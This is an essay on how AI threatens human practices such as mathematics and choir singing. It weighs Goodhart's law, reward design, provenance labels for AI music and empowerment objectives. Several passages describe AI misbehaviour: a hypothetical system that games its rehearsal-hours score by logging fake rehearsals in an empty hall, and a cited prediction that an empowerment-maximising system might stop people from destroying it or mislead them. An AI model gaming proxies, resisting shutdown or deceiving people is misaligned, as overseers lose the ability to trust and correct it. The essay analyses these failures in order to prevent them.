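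If $u$ is 0.01, the number of solved problems rises from 4 to 100 while the gain in understanding falls from 4 to 1. If $u$ is 0.05, both rise. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't guarantee a loss of understanding. The result depends on $u$, which is how much a person learns from a proof that a machine found. A mathematician whose career depends on the number of solved problems has little reason to find out how large $u$ is.

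### From one goal to a chain of five

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. He revises the goal each time he finds a way to meet it that would do mathematics little good.

People could meet the original goal with wrong solutions. Mathematicians with public email addresses were receiving supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis long before AI could write them. So Tao adds that somebody must verify the solutions. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and in many cases no expert has vouched for them. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to vouch for their own. Tao therefore adds clear exposition. Since a readable paper can still have no influence, he also requires other mathematicians to digest and accept the result. Finally, they should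 incorporate it into the settled theory of the field. That means stating it in its natural generality, connecting it to related results and finding the right proof, which may not be the first one.

| Link in the chain | What AI can do | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Find proofs, often faster than people can | Deciding which problems are worth solving |
| Verification | Translate proofs into a formal language and check them | Confirming that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend |
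| Exposition | Write fluent text, though often with the wrong emphasis | Conveying what they found difficult and why |
| Acceptance | Screen out papers with obvious faults | Reading the result and choosing to use it |
| Incorporation | Perhaps suggest simpler proofs and connections | Agreeing on what to teach the next generation |

Tao expects AI to get better at exposition, but warns that a proof can be too well written. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. AI can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes all over a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. By struggling through such papers he learned how Bourgain thought, and he came to seek them out. His story is convincing, but he is one of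 the most talented mathematicians alive, and other readers of Bourgain may have given up when they might have learned more from a polished version.

Tao's claim that the last two links depend on people is partly true by definition, because only mathematicians can make a result one that mathematicians accept. Much of the work that leads to acceptance is more ordinary, such as looking for missing references or noticing that two theorems are special cases of a third, and Tao doesn't show that AI will remain bad at it. But however good AI gets, people still have to read the result and decide to build on it.

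Mathematicians can referee only a limited number of papers. Suppose volunteers in a field can referee 100 papers a year, and its members write 100. AI then raises the number of submissions to 5,000, all of them correct, but the volunteers can still referee only 100. If editors choose papers at random, a student whose paper was once sure to get a referee now has a 2% chance. An automatic filter that removed nine-tenths of the submissions would raise this to 20%, provided it didn't remove the student's paper too. Extra referees would let the field accept more papers, which extra proofs wouldn't do. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for refereeing results, explaining them and incorporating them into the field.

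He also suggests not publishing a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Every published theorem would then be understood by at least one person. But an engineer may need to know that a theorem is true long before anyone can explain it. A public registry of formalized proofs, which Tao includes in a list of new projects, could meet that need without treating the proof as a finished contribution to mathematics.

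### Replies to the medalists

By September 16, more than 7,200 people had signed the medalists' declaration, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with cubes and took the differences between neighboring ones, then the differences between those:

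$$\begin{aligned} &1,\ 8,\ 27,\ 64,\ 125 \\ &7,\ 19,\ 37,\ 61 \\ &12,\ 18,\ 24 \\ &6,\ 6 \end{aligned}$$

The process ends in a constant, which is $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$ for cubes and $n!$ for $n$th powers. This didn't help him with Fermat's Last Theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

Gowers objects to the medalists' ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand things, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. Gowers says the declaration seems to imply that many mathematicians, including him, have the wrong temperament. (He has early access to some OpenAI models but says the company has never paid him.) Another medalist who didn't sign, Jacob Tsimerman, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta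 Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

Gowers is probably right that mathematicians have no single primary goal, and an AI system that inferred one from the declaration would misrepresent many of them. But that doesn't make the loss any smaller. A person who wants a problem solved can be glad when a machine solves it, but someone who wants to solve it themselves has lost the chance. Tsimerman wants to be first, and he can't be if a machine is faster. For such people, the activity is the goal, so the case for protecting it is more direct than the medalists' case, which defends the activity as a means to understanding.

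Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts that the medalists' objections will become less convincing over time. Standards of understanding have changed before, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so verified machine proofs would give them more results to build on. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody now misses the skill that satellite navigation replaced.

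The longitude example works well for people who use mathematics for some other purpose. A captain needs the ship's position, much as a patient needs the right drug. The example works less well for people who study mathematics to learn why something is true. GPS gives the captain everything navigation was for, but a proof that nobody has read gives these people almost nothing.

Nguyen also mentions the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, whose proof is thousands of pages long and more than any individual can fully absorb. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, uses the same example as a warning. After Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification in 1983, somewhat prematurely, interest in the subject declined, though rich questions remained. So mathematics can survive a proof that no one person has mastered, but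 a field can lose people once its famous problem is solved. This happened without AI, which suggests that the danger comes partly from how mathematicians choose what to admire. Calegari, who calls the October papers atrociously written, wants departments to hire people who return to such subjects and find what the first proof missed.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, agrees with the medalists that understanding matters more than results. But universities have evaluated mathematicians by their publications for decades, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what they rewarded. He also thinks no one should have expected corporations to share the profession's goals. In his view, the medalists, twenty-five of the profession's most famous members, wasted a chance to push for a change in how it gives credit.

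Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, makes a similar admission in *Slow Maths* (2026). She writes that mathematicians turned colleagues into heroes for their technical prowess and number of publications, and she compares AI to doping in a race that was already frantic. Doğan's criticism is fair to the declaration but less fair to Tao, whose August paper did call for rewarding different work. The criticism also makes the problem look harder, because if universities have rewarded the proxy for so long, they may keep rewarding it when it costs a few dollars to produce.

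The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects something similar in economics, where fewer people may carry certain ways of thinking in their heads once AI can give the right answer. He finds this disturbing, but he also appeals to Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen. People who already work in a field can see the losses but can't yet foresee most of the benefits. Cowen predicts more funding for mathematics and more interest in it, and suggests that people might also use AI to teach mathematical understanding. He rejects the medalists' claim that the outcome depends largely on those who control the technology, arguing that mathematicians are free to give jobs and prestige to people who explain theorems that AI has proved.

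The point about unseen benefits is a good reason not to ban AI from mathematics, since a proof may help people who have never heard of the problem. Cowen is also right that mathematicians control their own prizes, but they don't control everything their work depends on. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao says that even a rumor that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. That gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas secret, which would reverse centuries of open science. A new prize for explanation wouldn't remove that reason, though an AI company could weaken it by leaving other people's projects alone.

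### If AI also explains well

Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proofs but stay fundamentally limited elsewhere. The question matters because many proposals would shift credit toward things AI now does less well. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, offers one of the clearest in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants universities to reward "motivated explanations", which show how somebody might have thought of an idea. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves, whereas a proof can start with an unexplained definition. The author of a motivated explanation may also start with a wrong idea and repair it.

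Sanderson accepts that no program like Lean will ever check such explanations. A reader can still ask whether it's clear where each new idea came from, and that test may be good enough for a hiring committee. But if a machine learns to write such explanations too, a committee that counted them would have the same trouble as one that counts theorems. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) thinks it unwise to reward whatever AI currently does badly, because the models improve faster than universities adapt.

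Litt instead imagines a machine that understands its proofs, explains them beautifully and concentrates on questions people find interesting. He thinks mathematics would still need people, because the machine's answers would not in themselves produce human understanding. A machine can provide warmth or a correct diagnosis, but it can only help a person understand something, not understand it for them. A world with perfect explanations and no readers would therefore have none of what the medalists say they want.

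The argument from understanding therefore gives a strong reason to keep people learning mathematics, but a weaker reason to keep them proving new theorems. In the invented example, better explanations raise $u$, and when $u$ is above 0.04, the mathematician who uses AI learns more in a year than the one who doesn't. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), one mathematician similarly reports having used AI to understand ideas better. If machines came to explain mathematics better than people do, human expositors would also become less necessary.

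People would still have a reason to attempt problems themselves if attempting them is how they learn. Gowers got more from his rows of differences than he later would have from a lesson alone. A good AI tutor could withhold the answer and let a child look for the pattern, but the child has to care enough to look, knowing that the tutor could give the answer in a second. Chess players happily study positions that any phone can evaluate better, but most of them don't expect to make a living from chess, whereas most research mathematicians need a salary.

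Other reasons for valuing mathematical activity don't depend on understanding the most theorems per year. Antieau's favorite parts of the job, listed in *Fast math/slow math* (2026), include reading one paper for months, the thrill of chasing a theorem, and seeing a doctoral student bring in a first result. AI might improve the reading, but it could spoil the chase, and the student's first result would not mean the same to Antieau if the student had merely asked an AI for it. Antieau also accepts that scientists and engineers need mathematics quickly, and that mathematicians can't expect to keep their place in society if they refuse tools that help with society's problems.

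Hadari and Koberda go further and consider a future in which mathematics can advance without people. They still want to sustain human traditions of mathematics so that later generations can take part in them, which they call stewardship. This reason would still apply once AI could organize its own theories, unlike Tao's observation that AI learned from theories humans had organized. But present taxpayers would have to fund a choice for later generations, who may not want it. Keeping some departments open is a modest price for that choice, but the argument doesn't establish how many.

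### What would count as harm

If AI harms training, young mathematicians should be able to do less without it. Examiners could ask new PhDs to explain the main argument of their thesis and adapt it to a slightly different problem, then compare them with people who finished before these tools existed. A better test would be a randomized trial in which several departments give half of their first-year students AI help with a first research problem, then give all of them a new problem two years later without it. If the students who had used AI did worse, that would support the medalists' concern about training.

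Harm to the field's understanding is harder to measure. Researchers could count how many of the problem families in OpenAI's October release had, after three years, a human-written exposition that its author could defend in a seminar. They would need to look at the number as well as the share. If mathematicians had understood 100 of 400 families, three-quarters would still not be understood, but 100 might be more than they would otherwise have understood in that time.

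Nobody seems to have done either kind of study yet, and the existing evidence is mostly testimony about morale. The author whose understanding improved also reports that students and untenured researchers are alarmed. Klainerman writes that many younger mathematicians wonder whether to pursue the career, and blames confident predictions of superhuman AI for demoralizing them. *News, rumors, gossip* mentions a doctoral student who described a spiritual crisis after AI models constructed several counterexamples. These accounts are credible evidence of distress, but distressed students may still be learning a great deal. Hadari and Koberda also report a more hopeful response to the October release, as mathematicians began to hold seminars on the results and write their own expositions.

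A fall in the number of students would be ambiguous too. According to Boston Review, the United States has already lost about 200 mathematics PhDs this year because of cuts to graduate programs. To separate the effect of AI from that of the cuts, researchers could compare departments with similar cuts but different policies on AI, or ask applicants who turned down a place why they did so.

The lack of evidence is not very reassuring because so little time has passed. If a doctorate takes about five years, students who began in September 2026 will finish around 2031, and any loss of skill among them might not be obvious until they have students of their own. Any secrecy should show up much sooner. Mathematicians often end a talk or paper with a list of questions they hope somebody will answer. Counting those lists from 2025 onward would show whether people had stopped sharing them.

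## Writing the activity into an objective

Tests of young mathematicians could reveal that AI had harmed their training, but only after the harm was done. To avoid such harm, an AI system has to take the practice of mathematics into account when it decides what to do. The most direct way to ensure this is to give that activity its own term in the system's objective.

### Four options for the choir

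Suppose the council's system can supply next year's carols in four ways. It can buy machine recordings, leave the choir as it is, give the choir an AI coach that plays each singer's part and points out wrong notes, or make the choir rehearse five times as long, which exhausts the singers and spoils the singing. The council rates the quality of the carols out of ten.

| Option | Quality | Rehearsal hours | Quality plus 0.1 per hour | Same, but at most 4 points for hours |
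|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine recording | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Choir alone | 6 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Choir with AI coaching | 7.5 | 40 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Endless rehearsal | 5 | 200 | 25 | 9 |

A system that maximizes quality alone buys the machine recording. If each hour of rehearsal adds 0.1 points, the system chooses endless rehearsal by a wide margin. If the points for rehearsal are capped at 4, it chooses the coached choir, which most councils would probably want.

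Without a cap, no weight other than 0.1 would have worked either. Endless rehearsal outscores the machine once an hour is worth more than 0.02 points. The coached choir needs 0.0375 points an hour to match the machine, and at that weight endless rehearsal scores 12.5. The exact size of a cap matters much less, since any cap between 1.5 and 6.5 points leads to coaching. But the council could work out that range only because it already knew which option it wanted.

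Rehearsal hours are also a proxy for what the council cares about, which is people singing together. Suppose the system finds a fifth option, to buy the machine recording, rent the hall and log 40 hours of rehearsal that nobody attends. This scores 9 + 4 = 13 and beats everything in the table. The council could count attendance instead, and then minutes of audible singing, but each new measure would have its own loopholes, much as Tao had to keep revising the goal of solving problems. The cap limits what the system can gain by inflating the hours, but the system still gets full credit for 40 hours in an empty hall.

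### Rewarding what happened along the way

Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on how the system got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

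A concert with two carols shows how this can happen. Either the choir ($c$) or the machine ($m$) can perform each carol, and the council is equally happy with any concert in which the choir performs at least once. If the state records only which carol comes next, the reward for the concert is a number $r_1$ for the first performance plus a number $r_2$ for the second. The council's view requires

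$$r_1(c) + r_2(c) = r_1(c) + r_2(m) = r_1(m) + r_2(c)$$

The first equality means $r_2(c) = r_2(m)$, and comparing the first sum with the third gives $r_1(c) = r_1(m)$. The all-machine concert therefore gets the same total as the others, although the council rejects it. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A small penalty for each machine performance would put the all-machine concert last, but two choir performances would then score higher than one, and the council doesn't prefer two. If the council wanted exactly one carol from each performer, even this compromise would fail, because the scores of the two mixed concerts always add up to the same total as those of the two unmixed ones.

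The remedy is to record in the state whether the choir has performed yet that evening. The system can then get one point at the end of the concert if the choir has performed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which gives its own small counterexample, notes more generally that the limits Abel and colleagues found depend on keeping the description of the state fixed. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, likewise note that "never enter the room" becomes an ordinary goal about states once each state records the history that led to it.

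Recording everything gives the system far more cases to distinguish, though. Twenty rehearsals that each may or may not take place have over a million possible histories, while a running count has only 21 values. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable for a system to learn rewards over whole histories. Designers will usually keep a summary, and the system can't value any difference that the summary leaves out. A running count, for example, is the same for twenty rehearsals crammed into December as for twenty spread over the year.

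The council could also keep quality and singing separate instead of adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several separate Markov rewards can always pick out a chosen set of deterministic policies, which one reward sometimes can't. Similarly, the council could require a quality of at least 7 and between 30 and 60 hours of rehearsal. Of the options in the table, only the coached choir meets both conditions, and nobody has to decide how many hours a point of quality is worth. But the empty hall with the machine recording also meets them, so the council still needs to know who made what it hears.

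### Deezer's labels

Provenance attaches a summary of a recording's history to the recording, so a system can treat two songs differently even if they sound equally good. The streaming service Deezer does this on a large scale. It has run a detector for AI-generated music since the beginning of 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By November 2025, Deezer put the number at over 50,000. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported about 75,000 a day in April, and by October the number was nearly 90,000. On peak days, that was more than half of everything the service received.

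Deezer labels albums that contain AI-generated tracks, leaves the tracks out of its editors' playlists and removes them from algorithmic recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. The company plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that also removes them from a user's search results. In the company's 2025 survey, 45% of people who stream music said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer hasn't deleted the tracks, and says that deleting them or refusing to pay for them would need careful consideration.

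Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Typically, someone uploads many tracks and has software play them to collect royalties. If the tracks got 2% of streams and 85% of those were fake, real plays of them would make up 0.3% of all streams. This is weak evidence that listeners don't want AI music, because Deezer's own rules make it hard to come across. The fraud does suggest why Deezer excludes these tracks. The company says it does so to stop them from diluting the royalty pool, which would be a reason to exclude them even if it thought musicianship had no value in itself.

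A label on AI-generated music is only as accurate as the detector used to assign it. Most music generators turn a compressed representation into sound using layers that leave small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. These peaks depend on the generator's design, not the song, so a simple program can look for them. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reported 99.8% accuracy in tests of an early detector at Deezer, but warned that a good test score was not enough, because people can alter a track and new generators keep appearing.

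Later tests support the warning. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a collection of over 361,000 tracks. A method published by Deezer's researchers had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on human-made and AI-generated tracks) of 97.6%. When the pitch or tempo was changed, which anyone can do with free software, it missed 93.6% of the AI-generated tracks. Several other detectors performed much better after such changes but wrongly flagged more unfamiliar music by people. Deezer's published method wrongly flagged about 6% of recordings uploaded before 2010, while every other detector in that test wrongly flagged at least 20%.

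Deezer's live system may well be better than the published method, but even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mislabel about 90 human-made tracks a day if the service receives about as many of them as AI-generated tracks. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Deezer researchers, warns that a wrong label can do a musician irreparable harm and calls for a person to check before anyone acts on a detector's score. The paper's detector still works when someone speeds up or slows down a song, because it looks for the pattern of peaks wherever it has moved. It copes only partly with changes of pitch, and it needs retraining for each new kind of generator.

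Deciding what a detector should find is also a problem. Liu and colleagues included songs that people had made and an AI model had then remixed according to musicians' suggestions. Deezer's published method classified 36.8% of these as human-made. Those results are errors if the detector is supposed to find any use of AI, but correct if it is supposed to find only fully AI-generated songs, which is what Deezer's label means. Our coached choir would rightly pass, since people do all the singing. So would a session singer who was paid to record a carol in ten minutes and hated doing it. Deezer's label gives uploaders less reason to flood the service with generated songs, but it doesn't show whether anyone practiced, learned or enjoyed anything.

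### Fake rehearsals and watched singers

To give credit for singing, the council needs positive evidence that someone sang. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since a particular microphone recorded it, but the microphone could have been recording a loudspeaker. Drafts are also weak evidence, because if a school asks to see the stages of an essay, a chatbot can write a rough version, some crossed-out sentences and a note about what to fix.

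Closer monitoring makes faking harder. The council could get a more accurate count by installing cameras, asking the singers to wear microphones or having software count the voices, but any of these would also change the rehearsal. People go to rehearsals partly because they can sing badly in front of others who don't mind, and fewer will try the high note if a system is scoring it. A composer whose software logs every keystroke may avoid the silly ideas that sometimes lead to good ones. The records could also reach an employer, or a company that wants to train a generator on them.

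Occasional checks may be enough. Suppose that somebody from the council visits the hall unannounced, that the fake rehearsals score nothing if discovered, and that $p$ is the chance of discovery during the year. The expected score for the empty hall is $13(1-p)$, which falls below the coached choir's 11.5 when

$$p > 1 - \frac{11.5}{13} \approx 0.12$$

One visit every eight years, on average, would be just enough to deter faking. This result depends on a severe penalty and a visitor who can recognize a rehearsal, and a town with a hundred subsidized groups might face more elaborate frauds. But it shows that a measure can discourage faking without constant monitoring. Singers also have less reason to stage a rehearsal for the visitor if they can see what the council records and have some say over it.

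### Preserving what people can do

Some researchers would rather not count activities at all. They want AI systems to protect people's ability to act and leave people to decide what to do with it. *Empowerment*, a measure from 2005, expresses this ability as the greatest influence a person's actions $A$ could have on the next state $S'$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what happens next. If a choir leader can reliably choose any of four carols, the leader has two bits of empowerment. If the system plays the same carol whatever the leader does, the leader has none. The maximum is hard to calculate, so researchers often use *effective empowerment*, which is the influence of the actions a person tends to take.

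Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the idea to train a programming assistant. They reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. So they trained the assistant to fill in the longest stretch of code that a language model could predict well enough, then stop and leave the next decision to the programmer. In tests with a simulated programmer, this nearly tripled the number of hard problems solved, compared with an assistant trained only to continue the programmer's text.

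In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more than an ordinary one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The empowering assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, so some participants may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less. All the problems came from programming competitions, and nobody tested whether the participants became better programmers.

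That omission matters because beginners often learn from the predictable parts. Scales are about as predictable as music gets, but practicing them trains a fiddler's fingers. If an assistant took over everything predictable, the fiddler would be free to make the interesting decisions but would lack the skill to carry them out.

A system can also empower one person at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds, although the trained assistant had no incentive to harm anyone. An assistant working for the choir leader might similarly disempower the town's folk dancers by booking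 the hall every evening in case the choir needed it.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a measure that deals with this problem by including everyone. It starts from $C_h(g)$, roughly the probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if they tried, with a discount for delay. It then combines all the goals the person might have into individual power $I_h$, and all the people into a total $P$:

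$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta} \qquad\qquad P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The number $\zeta$, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, gives extra weight to goals a person can reliably achieve, and $\xi$ gives extra weight to people with little power. If $\xi = 1$ and two residents have two bits each, the total is 1. If one has four bits and the other none, it is about −0.09, so the system has a strong reason not to help the choir leader by shutting out the dancers. They show that in simple models such a system would avoid offering people too many options and would sometimes ask them to confirm an order. It would usually let people pause it, but would often stop them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about one another's behavior if that helped them achieve more. Nobody has yet tested these theoretical predictions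 on people.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 that maximizing empowerment, the older measure, can lead to very bad choices even when there are no bystanders. For example, a control panel with 1,000 audibly different echo settings would give its user about ten bits of influence, while a panel with four buttons that choose the carol would give only two. A system that maximizes empowerment would install the first panel even if everybody cared about which carol they heard and nobody cared about the echo. In the team's simulations, influence was correlated with the ability to achieve goals, but the two measures had different best states roughly half the time.

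Measuring goals instead of influence solves this problem but makes the result depend on which goals are listed. Suppose a resident might want to hear any of four carols, and the generator can supply them all. The resident has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power whether or not the hall is open, so the system has no reason to keep it open. If the list also includes singing each carol with neighbors, an open hall raises the resident's power to three bits. But the four added goals concern how the music is made, so the state has to record who sang. Heitzig and Potham hope to leave people's actual goals out of the objective, but someone still has to decide which possible goals to include.

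They also note that reducing people's dependence on the system requires an extra adjustment, such as making the system assume it might start acting at random. This seems especially useful for protecting practices, because a system that expected the generator to fail one day would have a reason to make sure some people in town could still sing.

### Recording why people care

A list of goals doesn't explain why anyone has them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this is a general weakness of describing people by their preferences. If somebody puts a career before their family, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or pressure. More of the reason is lost as information moves through institutions. A person's wish for connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then "daily active users" at the company, then quarterly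 revenue in the market.

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would represent what a value consists of, how it relates to other values and what would justify changing it. A preference model might record only that a singer prefers Thursday rehearsals to generated music. A thick model might add that rehearsals matter because members depend on one another to hold their parts, and that this helps newcomers feel at home in the town. If the rehearsal hall flooded, a system using the preference model might offer playlists, while one using the thick model would look for another room and have some basis for judging whether rehearsing by video was good enough.

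The proposal calls for the right information, but it's far from a working method. The paper calls these models "still mostly theoretical" and lists few existing ones. The models are also supposed to separate values from passing fads and addictions without favoring any particular idea of a good life, which will be difficult. People would disagree, for example, about whether a teenager who spends six hours a day writing prompts for a music generator has a compulsion or has found a new art. Edelman and colleagues object that attempts to clean up preferences bring in outside judgments about what is good for people. A thick model would need such judgments too, though they would be easier to find and dispute.

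### Saying it in words

AI companies already use a simpler method. They write down how they want a model to behave and train it to follow the text, which replaces a score for the activity with a judgment about each response. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, that lists human agency among five values but is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Under this version, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what that is.

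The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a more specific test of when people should rely on AI, which is whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

Suppose an alto asks a chatbot to write a harmony for a carol. The chatbot should probably write it under either document. If the alto had said the week before that they wanted to learn to write harmonies, Anthropic's test would be a reason to offer a hint first. OpenAI's text starts from the request, but it could support the same response because the earlier remark is also evidence of what the alto values. The difference may be small in practice, since the chatbot could ask which kind of help the alto wants.

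The council's case is harder for both. The person giving instructions is an official who wants ten good recordings at the lowest price, and the forty people who stand to lose something aren't part of the conversation. A general commitment to human agency doesn't determine how much the official should spend to protect theirs. A model could reasonably point out that canceling the hall would end the rehearsals, then follow the official's decision. This modest safeguard might prevent a council from closing its choir by accident.

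Edelman and colleagues count both the Model Spec and constitutional training as "values-as-text", and argue that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching. Their examples include AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They also warn that slogans can take over such a text. For example, the choir and the makers of the choral generator would both endorse a sentence about supporting human creativity. Still, written guidance can include reasons and exceptions that would be very hard to put into a formula. People can also read it and complain about it, which few residents could do with $\zeta$ and $\xi$.

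### Dividing the work

All these methods are attempts to settle in advance how much an activity is worth. The *Nature-of-Activities* approach, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues proposed in 2014, is instead a way to examine one activity at a time and decide which parts of it a machine should do. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) explains that the approach separates an activity's goal-directed aspect from its practice-oriented one. When a caregiver lifts a patient out of bed, the goal is to get the patient safely into a wheelchair. The practice is the relationship that develops between them, which matters to the patient and makes the patient more likely to be honest about symptoms. When a university counselor advises a student, the goal is a suitable list of courses, but the conversation may also help the student discover a new interest or calm down.

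Separating the two can suggest a better division of labor. Software could check that the student's courses fit together before the meeting, which would leave more time to talk. In the choir, booking the hall and removing hiss from the recordings are almost entirely goal-directed, so the AI system can do them. Singing on Thursdays is mostly practice, and learning the parts is a mixture of both. An AI coach could help an alto who can't read music learn a part at home, while the choir's leader still taught the group to listen to one another. This is roughly the coached choir from the table, but the council would have reached it by discussing what the coach should do, without assigning a value to an hour of rehearsal.

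The approach works less well if, as with Borgmann's stove, the practice depends on tasks that look purely practical. A robot could put out forty chairs, but a shy new tenor may first talk to someone while doing that chore. The division may also differ from person to person, since some patients would rather have a machine lift them than a stranger. And because the approach considers one task at a time, a choir could hand over its chairs, part-learning and choice of music, each for a good reason, and be left with much less to do together than anybody intended. The council should therefore review the whole evening occasionally, as well as each new tool.

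### Who decides what counts

Every method in this section depends on someone choosing a cap, a label, a list of goals or a line between goal and practice. Aizenberg and van den Hoven recommend making such choices visible in a *values hierarchy*, which connects a broad value to more specific norms and then to requirements that engineers can build. In one example, privacy implies informed consent, which implies that people must actively opt in. For the town, the value might be a shared musical life, the norm might be that anyone can take part, and the requirement might be a weekly rehearsal with no sight-reading test. A resident who disagrees can then say which step is wrong, which is much harder for someone who sees only "at most 4 points for hours".

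Schmer-Galunder wants the people a system affects to have the authority to interpret their own practices, because outsiders often misread them. At the cockfights the anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied in Bali, for example, men bet large sums at even odds on visibly outmatched birds. A system that learned from the bets would model the men as bad gamblers, when they were showing loyalty to their allies and protecting their standing. Similarly, the choir might keep singing a dreary carol every year because a member who has since died wrote it, and only the singers could explain why the system shouldn't replace it.

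But the same cockfights show why insiders can't be the only ones who decide. Women weren't allowed to take part, and one of the birds died. The men at the ringside could explain what the fight meant better than anyone else, but that didn't make them the right people to decide whether it should go on. A choir is less harmful, but it takes up a hall and money that others could use.

The singers should therefore decide what counts as a rehearsal and which kinds of help would spoil it, since they are best placed to judge. The council has to decide what the town can afford, after hearing from the folk dancers and the people who only listen. Both decisions should expire after a year or two, because the singers may come to like the coach, or find they have stopped listening to one another.

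## Agents that advance a practice only by its own standards

Even if the singers decide what counts as a rehearsal, the council's system still treats rehearsals as something to produce in the right amount. Peli Grietzer argues against caring about a practice this way in *After Orthogonality*, an essay The Gradient published in February 2026. He says that mathematicians advance mathematics by doing good mathematics and friends deepen a friendship by talking openly with each other, rather than trying to get as much mathematics or friendship as possible by any means available. His formula is "promote x x-ingly", and he wants AI agents to deliberate in the same way.

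### Good work that leads to more good work

Grietzer starts from *eudaimonia*, the ancient Greek idea of active, rational flourishing. He defines a *eudaimonic practice* as a network of actions, habits of action, resources and criteria for judging actions, in which actions that score well by those criteria reliably lead to later actions that also score well. The term "practice" comes from MacIntyre, but Grietzer's definition adds this causal link.

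Grietzer's main example is an older account by Tao of what makes mathematics good. Tao lists qualities such as elegance, rigor and strong theorems, and observes that work with one of them tends to lead to more work with the others. In his account, the best work also builds on earlier achievements and makes later ones possible. Grietzer compares this to health. A healthy tiger will probably still be healthy in five minutes, because its body repairs itself and its behavior keeps it alive. The same is true of a healthy human, so this can't fully define a healthy tiger, but it is an essential part of the definition.

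Grietzer turns this observation into the *material efficacy condition*. A practice can have its own standard of excellence only if, in ordinary circumstances, meeting the standard is also roughly the best way to bring about more excellence later. The comparison covers only actions within the practice. If $M$ is the set of mathematical acts open to somebody and $x(a)$ is how excellent act $a$ is, the same act should come out on top, or nearly so, by both measures:

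$$\arg\max_{a \in M}\; x(a) \;\approx\; \arg\max_{a \in M}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{future excellence} \mid a]$$

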